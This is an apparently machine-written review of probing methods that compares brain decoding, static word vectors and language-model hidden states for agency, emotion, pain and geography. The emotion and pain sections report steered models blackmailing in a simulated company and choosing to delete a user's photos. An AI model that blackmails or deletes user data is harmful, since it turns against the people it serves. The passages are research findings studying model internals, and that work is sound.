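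The method can matter as much as the data. In Anderson and colleagues' decoder, GloVe and the attributes performed about equally, but in their regression on the same brain images, the attributes contributed four times as much on their own as GloVe did. They could not explain the difference. Comparing raw distances may put text vectors at a disadvantage because it counts every number in the vector equally, when only a small part of what distinguishes the vectors may matter for brain activity. Fitted weights could pick out that part.

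The attributes might also have an advantage because they come from people's explicit judgements about meaning, and brain activity also comes from people thinking about meaning. Fernandino and Conant tested this in a behavioural experiment that measured how much faster 31 people recognised 210 nouns after a related word than after a less related one. Only experiential similarity had an independent effect on this difference in speed. It still predicted the difference after they controlled for other people's direct ratings of how similar the words were, so the attributes' advantage doesn't come simply from their being based on human judgements.

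A better test would use the hidden states of a current language model and fit the weights on training words, separately for each brain region. If the model still added nothing to the attributes for object nouns but did for abstract nouns, the kind of word would be the best explanation. If it added something everywhere, the earlier null results would have been due to word2vec and GloVe.

### Agency and appearance in the visual cortex

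The clearest evidence on agency comes from pictures of animals rather than words. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, responds differently to animate and inanimate things. The difference is gradual, with mammals producing a more "animate" pattern than insects. This could reflect how much of a mind people ascribe to an animal, or only how easily they recognise it as an animal by its looks. The two usually go together. Dogs and horses, for example, look more like typical animals than beetles do, and also seem to have more of a mind.

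Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, separated these explanations through their choice of animals. They had 16 people rate 40 animals for thought and feeling. They also measured how easy each animal is to recognise by its looks, using an image-recognition network and how quickly people found one picture among others. They then chose 12 animals for which these agency ratings and the network's measure were nearly uncorrelated. For example, a dolphin and a trout may look about equally like animals, but people think the dolphin has much more of a mind.

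Seventeen people viewed the pictures in a scanner. A classifier trained on their responses to other pictures of animate and inanimate things gave each animal an animacy score. The researchers compared the scores with agency by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

| Compared with the brain's animacy scores | τ |
|---|---|
| Agency | .30 |
| Looks, measured by the network | .16 |
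| Looks, measured by people's search times | .26 |
| Agency, after removing both measures of looks | .23 |
| Looks, after removing agency | .12 |
| Agency and looks together | .37 |
| Noise ceiling | .39 |

Agency thus predicts the brain's ordering of the animals beyond what their looks predict, and the two together come close to the ceiling. Looks contributed towards the back of the region and agency further forward. Because the comparison includes only animals, this result is much more specific than a high correlation across people, animals and objects. However, it rests on only twelve animals, and although the statistical tests show that it holds across people, they don't show that it would hold for another dozen species.

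"Agency" also has an unusual meaning here. Thorat and colleagues averaged the ratings of thought and feeling because the two correlated at .70, as highly as the noise in the ratings allowed. Their measure therefore combines agency (thought) with experience (feeling). Ratings of robots could separate the two, since people credit robots with some agency but little feeling, but ratings of animals apparently can't. The raters also didn't judge whether the animals have goals.

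Later experiments support agency as part of the explanation, but not all of it. In one, animals with faces produced a more animate pattern of brain activity than animals without faces, which the researchers attributed to properties that go with having a face, such as being able to move and think. Other experiments found that objects made to look like animals produce patterns close to those of real animals, so appearance matters even when people know the object is lifeless. The 128 photographs that people rated on five dimensions of animacy were chosen to separate those dimensions. Agency, movement, unpredictability and looking like an animal each explained some of the brain activity, but being alive did not.

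### From decoding to use

As with a probe, it can be unclear what a decoder trained on brain activity is detecting. If it separates words for people from words for tools, it may be detecting intentions, faces or even word length. Anderson and colleagues decoded one person's brain images better from other people's images than from the attributes and GloVe combined, but they note that such a decoder may also be using spelling and grammar.

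Testing on material in a different form removes some of these clues. *Stimulus-independent neural coding of event semantics* decoded which event a sentence described. When the test sentences differed in structure and form from the training sentences, decoding became much worse in early perceptual regions but remained robust in regions associated with meaning. Decoding from the early visual regions had evidently relied on how the sentences looked.

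Even a perfect control of this kind would not show that the brain uses the decoded information. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein argued in *Decoding the Brain* (2019) that researchers rely on a false principle, the decoder's dictum, which holds that if one can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. A decoder uses any difference in activity that helps it, so what an experimenter can read from thousands of voxels at once may be a by-product that no other part of the brain uses.

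Defenders of decoding often reply that linear decoders are a special case. A neuron can add up weighted inputs, so other neurons could use information that a weighted sum can extract. But this shows only that the information is available to neurons, and even that is uncertain, because a voxel averages the activity of a very large number of neurons and no neuron receives voxels as input. The philosopher Adina Roskies (2021) is more optimistic about similarity analysis, and argues that it gives a limited but important view of the large-scale structure of neural representations.

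Ritchie and colleagues recommend connecting decoding to behaviour. Thorat and colleagues describe an earlier result that does this. People recognised an animal as animate faster when its brain pattern lay further from a classifier's boundary between animate and inanimate. If the classifier had picked up an irrelevant by-product, there would be no obvious reason for this distance to predict reaction times. The result doesn't show that the region represents agency, because people also recognise typical-looking animals faster. Showing that would require evidence that the part of the pattern specific to agency predicts a judgement about agency, such as how readily people think an animal acted on purpose.

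Fernandino and Conant's experiment on recognition speed is behavioural evidence for experiential attributes in general. It shows that experiential similarity affects how people process words, but not that the activity patterns measured with fMRI cause the effect.

Data from people with brain damage can test the connection more directly, but so far they have not confirmed it. Swiderski and colleagues identified pictured concepts from brain activity well above chance in people with aphasia, but decoding accuracy did not correlate significantly with the patients' scores on language tests. The concepts may be intact and the patients may have trouble finding the words, or the decoder may have used activity that contributes little to language. With only six patients, a correlation had to exceed .81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

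## Emotion and pain in large language models, compared with word vectors

Recent studies of emotion and pain in large language models use methods similar to those for nouns, verbs and brain recordings, but they predict the state that the writer of each text set out to describe. Researchers label a sentence about a knife cutting a finger as pain, for example, and a story about a man who has lost everything as desperation. These labels are neither ratings of words nor judgements of which beings can feel. Without raters, there is no noise ceiling, and the labels are accurate only if the texts convey the intended states.

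### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, looked for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated much of their work on Google's Gemma 2 27B and describes the procedure in detail:

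1. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states at a layer about two thirds of the way up. They started from the 50th token, because the emotion may not be clear before that.
3. They averaged the results over the stories for each emotion e and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gives the direction v(e) = h̄(e) − h̄.
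4. They removed from v(e) the strongest principal components of the hidden states for emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to cover half the variance there.

This method is close to the seed-word method, but it uses whole stories as seeds. The researchers score a text for an emotion by projecting it onto that emotion's vector, v(e), without fitting any weights to ratings. Hollowell checked 300 of the newly generated stories by hand and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion.

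The directions predict which emotion a character in a story feels. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

Human ratings are used only after the directions have been computed. The first two principal components of the 171 directions roughly match how pleasant an emotion is and how much arousal it involves. Across 45 emotion words that people rated in the 1970s, the components correlated with the ratings at .81 for pleasantness and .66 for arousal. Hollowell found .72 and .67 with Gemma, but with so few words, the difference between .81 and .72 could easily be chance.

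The arousal result is less secure than the one for pleasantness. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, rebuilt the directions in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation for pleasantness peaked at .76 in one and .83 in the other. The correlation for arousal never exceeded .21 with stories written by Apertus but reached .45 with stories written by Gemma, so the directions partly reflect the texts used to build them.

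Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude by adding a direction to its hidden states while it generated text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards *desperate* and away from *calm* raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way lowered it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", but they don't claim that it feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think the directions may be better described as representations of emotion concepts.

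### A pain direction and its overlap with fear

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction representing pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main data set has 200 first-person sentences ending in "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls about fear, negative emotions such as anger, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the mean hidden state for the pain sentences minus the mean for the controls, again with the strongest principal components removed, in this case those of the controls.

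The direction's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence projects further along it than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives .50 and perfect separation gives 1. On sentences not used to build the direction, the AUC ranged from .91 to 1.00 across models.

A direction that separates pain from controls might only represent distress in general. Tagliabue and colleagues showed in a September 2026 revision that the pain direction's similarity to directions for fear and negative emotion depends on the control set. The average cosines were initially .12 with fear and .21 with negative emotion, which seemed to be evidence that the pain direction represents more than general distress. When they built every direction by subtracting only neutral sentences, the cosines rose to .58 and .77.

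To see how this can happen, suppose that each hidden state consists of two numbers, one for how unpleasant a situation is and one for how much it hurts. Neutral sentences are at (0, 0), sentences about fear are at (2, 0) and sentences about pain are at (2, 1). Half the control sentences are neutral and half are about fear.

- Subtracting the neutral sentences gives (2, 1) for pain and (2, 0) for fear, with a cosine of .89.
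- Subtracting the mean of all the controls, (1, 0), gives (1, 1) for pain, and its cosine with fear falls to .71.
- The controls differ from each other only in unpleasantness, so removing their strongest principal component leaves (0, 1) for pain, and the cosine is 0.

The hidden states are the same in all three cases, so a small cosine shows that something distinguishes pain from other bad states, but not that pain and fear have little in common. With the neutral baseline, pain and negative emotion share .77² = 59% of their squared length.

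### The same decoders with averaged word vectors

The researchers chose or commissioned these texts for their content, so their vocabulary alone might produce the directions. Barenholtz tested this by using static vectors in place of hidden states. Each sentence or story became the plain average of its words' vectors from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, and the rest of the analysis followed the original studies. For pain, Barenholtz used Tagliabue and colleagues' own sentences:

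| Test of the pain direction | Averaged word vectors | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, natural sentences | .85 to .88 | .91 to 1.00 |
| AUC, sentences from a rigid template | .77 to .80 | .85 to .94 |
| Cosine with fear, all controls subtracted | −.01 to .05 | .12 |
| Cosine with fear, neutral sentences subtracted | .54 to .61 | .58 |
| Cosine with sadness | .10 to .19 | .38 |

The language models separate pain from the controls better than averaged word vectors do, but the word vectors achieve most of the same separation. The word vectors' results also depend on the control set in almost exactly the same way. Keyword counts reached only .73 on the natural sentences, so a researcher who used them as the only baseline would have underestimated how well pain can be separated from the controls using words alone.

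Another control used descriptions of injuries that cause no pain. In the language models, these scored below descriptions of real pain, which suggests that the direction does not simply detect injury. They also scored lower with averaged word vectors, so passing this control doesn't require a model that understands the sentence.

The word vectors did worst on intense positive experiences, which they separated from pain with an AUC of only .66 to .71. Their pain direction therefore seems to respond partly to intensity. The language models separated the two in every case, though their pain direction may also respond somewhat to intensity. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that the pain direction in Llama-3.1-8B has a cosine of .24 with joy and .16 with anger. The cosine with joy may be higher because Tagliabue and colleagues' controls include anger but not joy.

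### Why banning a word leaves its vocabulary

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a smaller model. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUC of .84 to .88, on topics not used to build the directions. Classification among all twelve emotions was correct for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always naming the most common emotion. Directions built without any stories, using only the static vectors of the twelve emotion words, had an AUC of .75 to .80.

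This can work even though the stories never name the emotion, because static vectors record which words often occur near each other. Sofroniew and colleagues' example story for *desperate* is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. It avoids *desperate* but uses many words that often occur near it in other texts. Banning the emotion word removes one large contribution to the averaged vector's projection, but the small contributions from these other words still add up. Forty words that each score 0.1 above the norm contribute as much as a single word that scores 4 above it.

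The stories might be unusual because their writer was working around a ban. Barenholtz therefore also used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form. Removing them lowered the AUC by only about .01, from .79–.82 to .78–.81.

These results show how much can be predicted from vocabulary, but not how much better Claude does, because nobody has scored Claude on the same stories. Hollowell made a more direct comparison within Gemma by averaging the model's fixed input vectors over the tokens of each story. These averages had a correlation of .48 with pleasantness, compared with .72 at the layer used for the main analysis. For arousal, the correlations were .18 and .67, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to compute arousal itself.

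That conclusion may be too strong, because the correlation uses only the second principal component, and in Gemma's early layers arousal aligned better with other components. A ridge probe might still recover arousal from the input vectors. Hollowell cites earlier work that predicted people's ratings of pleasantness and arousal from static vectors, even though arousal did not appear among the leading components.

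### Countries and centuries

The clearest evidence on what such probes recover comes from places and dates, because every place has a known latitude and country. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave models of the Llama-2 family the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They used ridge regressions to predict each place's coordinates and each figure's year of death from the hidden state at the end of the name. With the largest model, R² was .91 for coordinates and .84 for year of death. They took this as evidence that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

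They also saw that the map could come from the probe rather than the model. If the hidden states encode only which country a place is in, the probe can still learn each country's average latitude from the training labels and place every town at the centre of its country, much as a category-mean baseline would.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out of the probe's training data, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes tended to get the relative position of a new country right but not its absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

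Barenholtz measured the role of groups directly on the same data, with a comparison in which the predictor knows each place's true country or each person's true century and nothing else:

| Predictor | R², latitude | r within countries | R², year of death | r within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | .47 | .06 | .50 | .05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .76 | .20 | .70 | .10 |
| Llama-2-7B | .88 | .35 | .78 | .12 |
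| Mean of the true group | .96 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Country explains 96% of the variance in latitude, so a predictor can score very well without any information about where in a country a place lies. Within countries, every representation orders places poorly, although Llama-2 is clearly better than GloVe. Replacing Llama-2's prediction for each place with its average prediction for that place's true country would raise R² from .88 to .93.

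Ordinary words can carry this kind of information, such as a place's longitude, without stating it. The names of eastern places are closer in vector space to British spellings like *learnt* and *centred*, and the names of western places are closer to the names of American universities.

Part of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which have one vector for each place or person. For items with such a vector, the article vectors reached an R² of .79 for latitude and .80 for year of death, compared with .89 and .82 for Llama-2. The comparison favors the article vectors, because a language model has to identify the place or person from the name. Even so, the median error for places was 760 km for Llama-2 and 2,450 km for the article vectors.

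The results within centuries need more caution, because a century is a small part of a range of nearly 3,000 years, and Llama-2's median error was 95 years. A model that represents time, but only roughly, would also fail to order people within a century. Holding out whole periods is a better test. The language models did somewhat better on it, with an R² of .11 for Pythia and .19 for Llama-2, while all the static vectors scored below zero. With whole continents held out, the language models and the static vectors all scored below zero.

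### Removing what static vectors predict

Similar scores don't show that two representations contain the same information. Barenholtz therefore removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from static vectors:

1. Let A be the table of hidden states and S the table of static vectors for the same names. Fit a table of weights B by ridge regression, on the training names only, so that SB comes as close as possible to A.
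2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual R = A − SB.
3. Train a new probe on R and test it on new names.

The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the hidden states, but most of the information the probe used. For Llama-2, R² fell from .88 to between .27 and .39 for coordinates, and from .78 to about .3 for year of death. R² stayed almost the same when the same amount of variance was removed along random directions, or when the procedure was repeated with static vectors assigned to the wrong names.

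Llama-2 could still store more than word associations. If it had a detailed map, its hidden states and the static vectors would both still correlate with country, so the subtraction would also remove the large-scale part of the map.

Barenholtz separated these possibilities further by removing each place's country from the hidden states. R² fell to about zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the original had. For latitude in Llama-2, the correlation rose from .35 to .55, presumably because the original probe had used its weights mainly to tell countries apart. Removing whatever else static vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to .46. Llama-2 therefore contains information about position within a country, most of which these static vectors cannot linearly predict. A probe trained on all groups at once can score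 low within groups even when the hidden states contain the relevant information.

### Where the language models do better

In an October 2026 revision, Tagliabue and colleagues tested static vectors on their own data. The vectors also separated pain from controls, with an AUC of .84 to .88, but did not reproduce other results. The pain directions from natural and templated sentences had an average cosine of .61 in the language models and only .14 to .30 with static vectors.

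The language models differed most from the static word vectors in how they separated harm to the model from the user's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations, including some in which the user insults or threatens the model and some in which the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, conversations with harm aimed at the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than those about the user's suffering. The difference ranged from −.44 to .30 across the four sets of static vectors.

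The wording of the insults does not explain this. When Tagliabue and colleagues changed "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" and rewrote 59 other conversations in the same way, the scores fell by about half a standard deviation. An average of word vectors hardly changes when one pronoun replaces another.

This is good evidence that the direction depends on context, but weaker evidence that it represents the model's own pain. The difference was nearly as large (.98) when the roles were reversed and the user was about to reply, so the direction may follow whoever speaks next. Averaging also discards word order, so this baseline is easy to beat on any question of who does what to whom. Counts of word pairs such as *you are* might already capture some of the difference.

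Sofroniew and colleagues' graded scenarios are a better test of the emotions themselves because they vary one quantity and keep the wording nearly constant. In an invented example, a message says that a child has been missing for ten minutes, three hours or two days. The fear vocabulary is the same each time, so a fear score that rises with the time missing must depend on what that time means for the child. Barenholtz points out that averaged word vectors cannot test such scenarios, and considers the scenarios and steering the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

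Static word vectors cannot be used to test steering because they produce no behaviour to change. Tagliabue and colleagues steered a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B while it chose between two buttons. When one button deleted the user's photos and the other did nothing, the model chose deletion in 75% of trials with pain steering, 59% with sadness, 13% with random directions, 3% with fear and 0% without steering. When the other button turned on a lamp, it chose deletion in 83% of trials with pain and 10% with sadness.

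Steering with the pain direction clearly affects the model's choices, though it is hard to say how. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model chose the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. It also chose a button labelled as relieving its pain less often than it did without steering.

Directions that carry a lot of information can also have little effect on a model's performance. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models to tell positive from negative tweets, with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the directions from the hidden states lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of matched size did.

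### The same comparison for agency ratings

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of language models' hidden states with static word vectors on VanArsdall and Blunt's goal ratings. Neu and colleagues compared goals axes from static vectors and from words in context, but only on judgements about verbs. Chersoni and colleagues did not test whether predicted Human ratings order people correctly. A related result suggests that hidden states may not predict the goal ratings better than static vectors do. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), fastText and word2vec matched people's judgements of word similarity better than BERT and GPT-2 did.

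For nouns, the comparison would use the same 1,200 words, the same ridge regression and vectors reduced to the same length. Suppose R² for goals is .64 with static vectors and .74 with the hidden states of a current model. The gain of .10 could come from identifying rarer nouns like *cobbler* as names for people, or from better ordering the nouns for people by how far those people have goals. If the correlation among the nouns for people rose from .30 to .50, better ordering would explain at least part of the gain, but if it stayed at .30, better identification would be the likelier explanation. The separate test on nouns for people is still needed because a probe trained on all nouns may fail to capture differences among those for people, as Llama-2's did with places in the same country. Subtracting what static vectors predict would then show whether the hidden states contain information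 about goals that the static vectors don't.

Sentences allow a stricter test, modelled on the graded scenarios. People could rate how far a robot thinks ahead after reading that it considered one, five or twenty moves before choosing. The averaged word vectors for these sentences would differ almost entirely because of the number. If a model's agency score rose with the ratings, the researcher would still need to check whether the score rises with larger numbers in general, for example by using sentences that say the robot weighs one, five or twenty kilograms. An agency score should rise with the number of moves but not with the weight.

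## What recoverability says about a model's concepts

Suppose that a probe on a current model's hidden states predicted people's goal ratings better than static word vectors do, even among nouns for people. Four claims about the model might then seem to follow, but they need different evidence:

1. The hidden states contain information about agency. This is nearly trivial, since in principle even random vectors would contain it.
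2. The information is easy to read out. A linear probe that predicts the ratings of new words is enough to show this.
3. The model uses the information. To show this, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes to match.
4. The model has a concept of agency. It would have to use the same information about physicians, robots and characters in a story, and it would have to be capable of mistakes, such as treating a tornado as if it had intentions.

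Neu and colleagues, Lebani and Lenci, and Proietti and colleagues all measured how easily a probe can read out agency, but their results don't show that any model uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues' objection to decoding the brain applies here too, because an experimenter may read something from the hidden states that the rest of the model does not use.

### Information that a network does not need

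*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the problem to researchers training the probe after the model. The probe's score therefore depends on the model's vectors but not on how the model uses them.

Researchers also choose the property in advance, so a probe for agency can't show that the model sorts things in some other way. Belinkov mentions a method that instead looks for clusters in the hidden states, and one cluster it found corresponded to being a person. An agency probe would also work fairly well on a model that sorted things by personhood.

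Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode a property that does not help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. They then trained probes to identify the tense of other sentences from the networks' vectors. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training data had included other tenses and 50% for guessing.

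Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance. In a simpler experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Although *c* was irrelevant to the task, a probe could identify the strings that contained it with accuracy far above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, presumably because they had less room for irrelevant information.

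These networks are much smaller and older than current language models, and their task was narrower. Agency is probably useful for predicting text in general, since *decided* is more likely to follow *the physician* than *the pebble*. But the distinction between people and objects may be enough for this. The finer differences among people that a probe detects could still be as irrelevant to the model as the letter *c*.

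### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three testable criteria for saying that a language model's hidden states represent a property. Harding intends the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

**Information.** The hidden states must carry information about the property. A probe that does well on new items shows that they do, because the initial uncertainty minus the probe's average loss is a lower limit on that information. If half of all nouns name things with goals, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given noun does. A probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.6 bits about having goals.

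An agency probe passes this test easily, but so do probes for being alive and for likeness to a person. Even a probe that detects only categories would pass. The test therefore can't show which of several correlated properties the hidden states represent.

**Use.** The model must use the information to perform its task. The test is to reduce the information about the property, leave other information unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives the example of a model that continues *the man with the children*. If the model normally prefers *is* but gives *is* and *are* equal probability after the change, it was using information about singular and plural. If it switches from *is* to *was*, the change has damaged something else.

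For agency, the change should make the model's output distinguish less sharply between a physician, who can decide something, and a pebble, which can't. It should not affect whether the model writes *decides* or *decided*. Static word vectors can't be tested this way because they are a table of numbers with no output.

A hidden state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that BERT classifies the sentence *John danced waltzes across the room* as unacceptable because its hidden state represents *waltzes* as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would change the hidden state until probes classify *waltzes* as a noun, and then check whether BERT classifies the sentence as acceptable.

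Suppose a model answers that the net in *The net caught the fish* chose to catch it. If the net's hidden state has a high volition score, and lowering the score to the human rating corrects the answer, the model has misapplied the concept. A high probe score alone would not show this, because the probe may inaccurately score a hidden state that the model's later layers use correctly.

Harding defines these tests for properties with a fixed set of labels, so they need adapting for ratings. In the test of use, one could move every predicted rating to the average, so that the probe gives every word the same rating. In the test of misrepresentation, one would move a word's predicted rating to its human rating.

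Some accounts of representation set a lower standard. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world if representing only means carrying information. On that view, a successful agency probe would be enough to show that a model represents agency. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and that the state carrying the information plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

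Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always reads a map upside down still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost. By the same reasoning, a model that consistently treated storms as agents could still represent agency. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts.

For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds criteria of coherence and uniformity (roughly, that the representation works the same way across topics) but treats a misrepresentation criterion as redundant. All these accounts except the purely informational view require evidence that the model uses the representation.

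### Removing a direction

The usual way to test use is to delete the property from the hidden states and measure the damage. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2021. For agency, it would work as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for agency to the hidden states at one layer, which gives a direction f.
2. Subtract from each hidden state h its component along f, so that the new state is h′ = h − (h·f/‖f‖²)f.
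3. Fit a new probe to the altered states and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear probe does better than guessing, since the model may encode agency along several directions.
4. Let the later layers continue from the altered states, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.
5. Repeat with the same number of random directions, because any large enough change will do some damage.

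Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model and found, as Belinkov reports, that removing a property sometimes does little damage even when a probe can easily predict it. Giulianelli and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in 2018, when they used a probe's errors to adjust a model's hidden states and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects in number. The two results are compatible, because a model may use some of the properties that probes detect and not others.

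One method of linear concept erasure removes the directions of one probe after another, while some other methods solve directly for the best directions to remove. Levy and colleagues used one of the direct methods to erase gender stereotypes from BERT's vectors, which left a linear probe at chance. But the score on a test of whether stereotyped words are closer to words for career or family fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, where anything above 0.8 is high. If a model's output stayed the same after such an erasure, the later layers might be using information that the erasure had missed.

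Levy and colleagues' figures describe vectors rather than output. Khan and colleagues tested output in small Qwen models, where removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points more than random removals did. The models may hardly use these directions, or they may have other information that serves the same purpose.

For agency, large damage would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions, that the direction for having goals is (1, 0), and that the direction for being alive is (.8, .6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is .8. A hidden state for *physician* at (3, 1) scores 3 for goals and .8 × 3 + .6 × 1 = 3 for being alive. Removing the goals direction moves it to (0, 1), where it scores 0 for goals and only .6 for being alive. If the model then writes nonsense about physicians, the reason may be that the hidden state no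 longer represents them as living things.

A fairer test removes only the part of the goals direction that is perpendicular to being alive, which is the direction (.6, −.8). *Physician* then moves to (2.4, 1.8). Its score for being alive is still 3, and its score for goals is 2.4, the value predicted by its score for being alive (.8 × 3), so nothing specific to goals remains. But the hidden state has moved by only 1 unit instead of 3, so the effect on the output may be too small to detect. Controlling for thought, movement and likeness to a person as well would leave even less to remove.

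Overlapping directions and correlated properties are different problems, and Harding points out that either can occur without the other. Even if a model encoded life and goals along perpendicular directions, nearly all the physicians and presidents in a test would have both. Researchers therefore need test items that have much more of one property than the other, such as a company, which has goals but isn't alive, or a clam, which is alive but presumably has few goals. If the two properties still can't be separated, Harding allows that it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the hidden states represent.

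### Adding a direction

Steering, which the studies of emotion and pain also used, adds a direction instead of removing one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used it to correct a model's mistakes. Their prompts gave each of several names a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. They trained a probe to read the right task from the hidden state at the end of the question. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they added to the hidden state a vector half its length, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's, and then ran the remaining layers.

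The fully trained Pythia-1.4B gave 271 wrong answers. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of them, while steering in a random direction of the same length corrected 21, so the choice of direction clearly matters. Steering towards the true answer, which requires knowing that answer already, corrected 241.

Ravulapalli and Chadha add that this doesn't show the unmodified model uses the direction. Adding a vector half as long as the hidden state may take the model well outside its normal range. Harding raises this worry about interventions in general, and also the opposite worry that later layers may compensate for a change and hide its effect.

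Correlated properties complicate steering just as they complicate removal. In the two-dimensional example, adding 2 units along the goals direction raises the score for goals by 2 and the score for being alive by 1.6. If the steered model writes that a pebble decided to roll downhill, it may be treating the pebble as alive, as a person or as a character in a fairy tale. A researcher should therefore also steer by the same amount along the directions for life and thought for comparison, much as Tagliabue and colleagues compared pain with fear and sadness. Steering along the goals direction should change answers about what the pebble intends more than answers about whether it breathes.

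Instead of using directions, researchers can also copy a hidden state from one sentence to another. The sentences *John took aim and broke the window* and *John tripped and broke the window* differ mainly in whether John meant to break it. One could copy the hidden state at *window* from the first sentence into the second, then ask the model whether John broke the window on purpose. If the answer changes to yes, the copied state carried information that the model uses to answer the question. That information might be about aiming rather than intention, though, so this test also needs many different descriptions. Harding adds that the test assumes the copied state represents its own sentence correctly.

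### Right in the hidden state and wrong in the answer

A probe can be correct even when the model's answer is wrong. In another set of 400 trials with Pythia-1.4B, the model gave 272 wrong answers, and Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe identified the right task in 225 of these cases, or 83%. Random guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17% of the time. This result does not necessarily mean that the model had the right answer and failed to output it.

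They show with a small example why this doesn't follow. Suppose the right answer is A half the time and B half the time. The model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when the right answer is A and −1 when it is B. The model then always answers A and is wrong half the time, but the right answer can be worked out from the score for B. A probe on either the hidden states or the scores would therefore always be right. The hidden states contain no information about the right answer that the scores lack, even though the model's answers are often wrong.

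The fair comparison is therefore between a decoder of the hidden states and a decoder of the model's scores for the possible answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained both and tested them on prompts with new wording. On the model's 193 wrong answers, the hidden-state decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder was right 18% of the time. They detected no advantage for the hidden states, but the test could easily have missed one because neither decoder did clearly better than picking one of the six tasks at random.

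In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states contain more than the output reveals. They used 50 questions to find the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. With Gemma-2-2B, choosing the answer that lay furthest in the direction of this difference got 66.5% of a set of science questions right, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

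This comparison favours the hidden states, because only the direction was fitted to labelled answers. The probability of an answer also depends on how common its wording is, and a decoder with 50 labelled examples might learn to correct for that. The result shows that labelled examples can make the model more useful, but it doesn't establish that the output lacks the information.

In the corresponding study of agency, the researcher would first prompt the model to rate each noun for goals from 1 to 7, and record the probability of each number. The researcher would then fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from these seven probabilities, add the hidden state, and see whether R² rises for new nouns. If it didn't, we would learn nothing about the model from the probe that we couldn't learn by prompting. There is some reason to expect a small gain, since Tjuatja and colleagues used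 prompting alone and got a correlation of .94 with people's judgements of whether a noun is more likely to name an agent or a patient.

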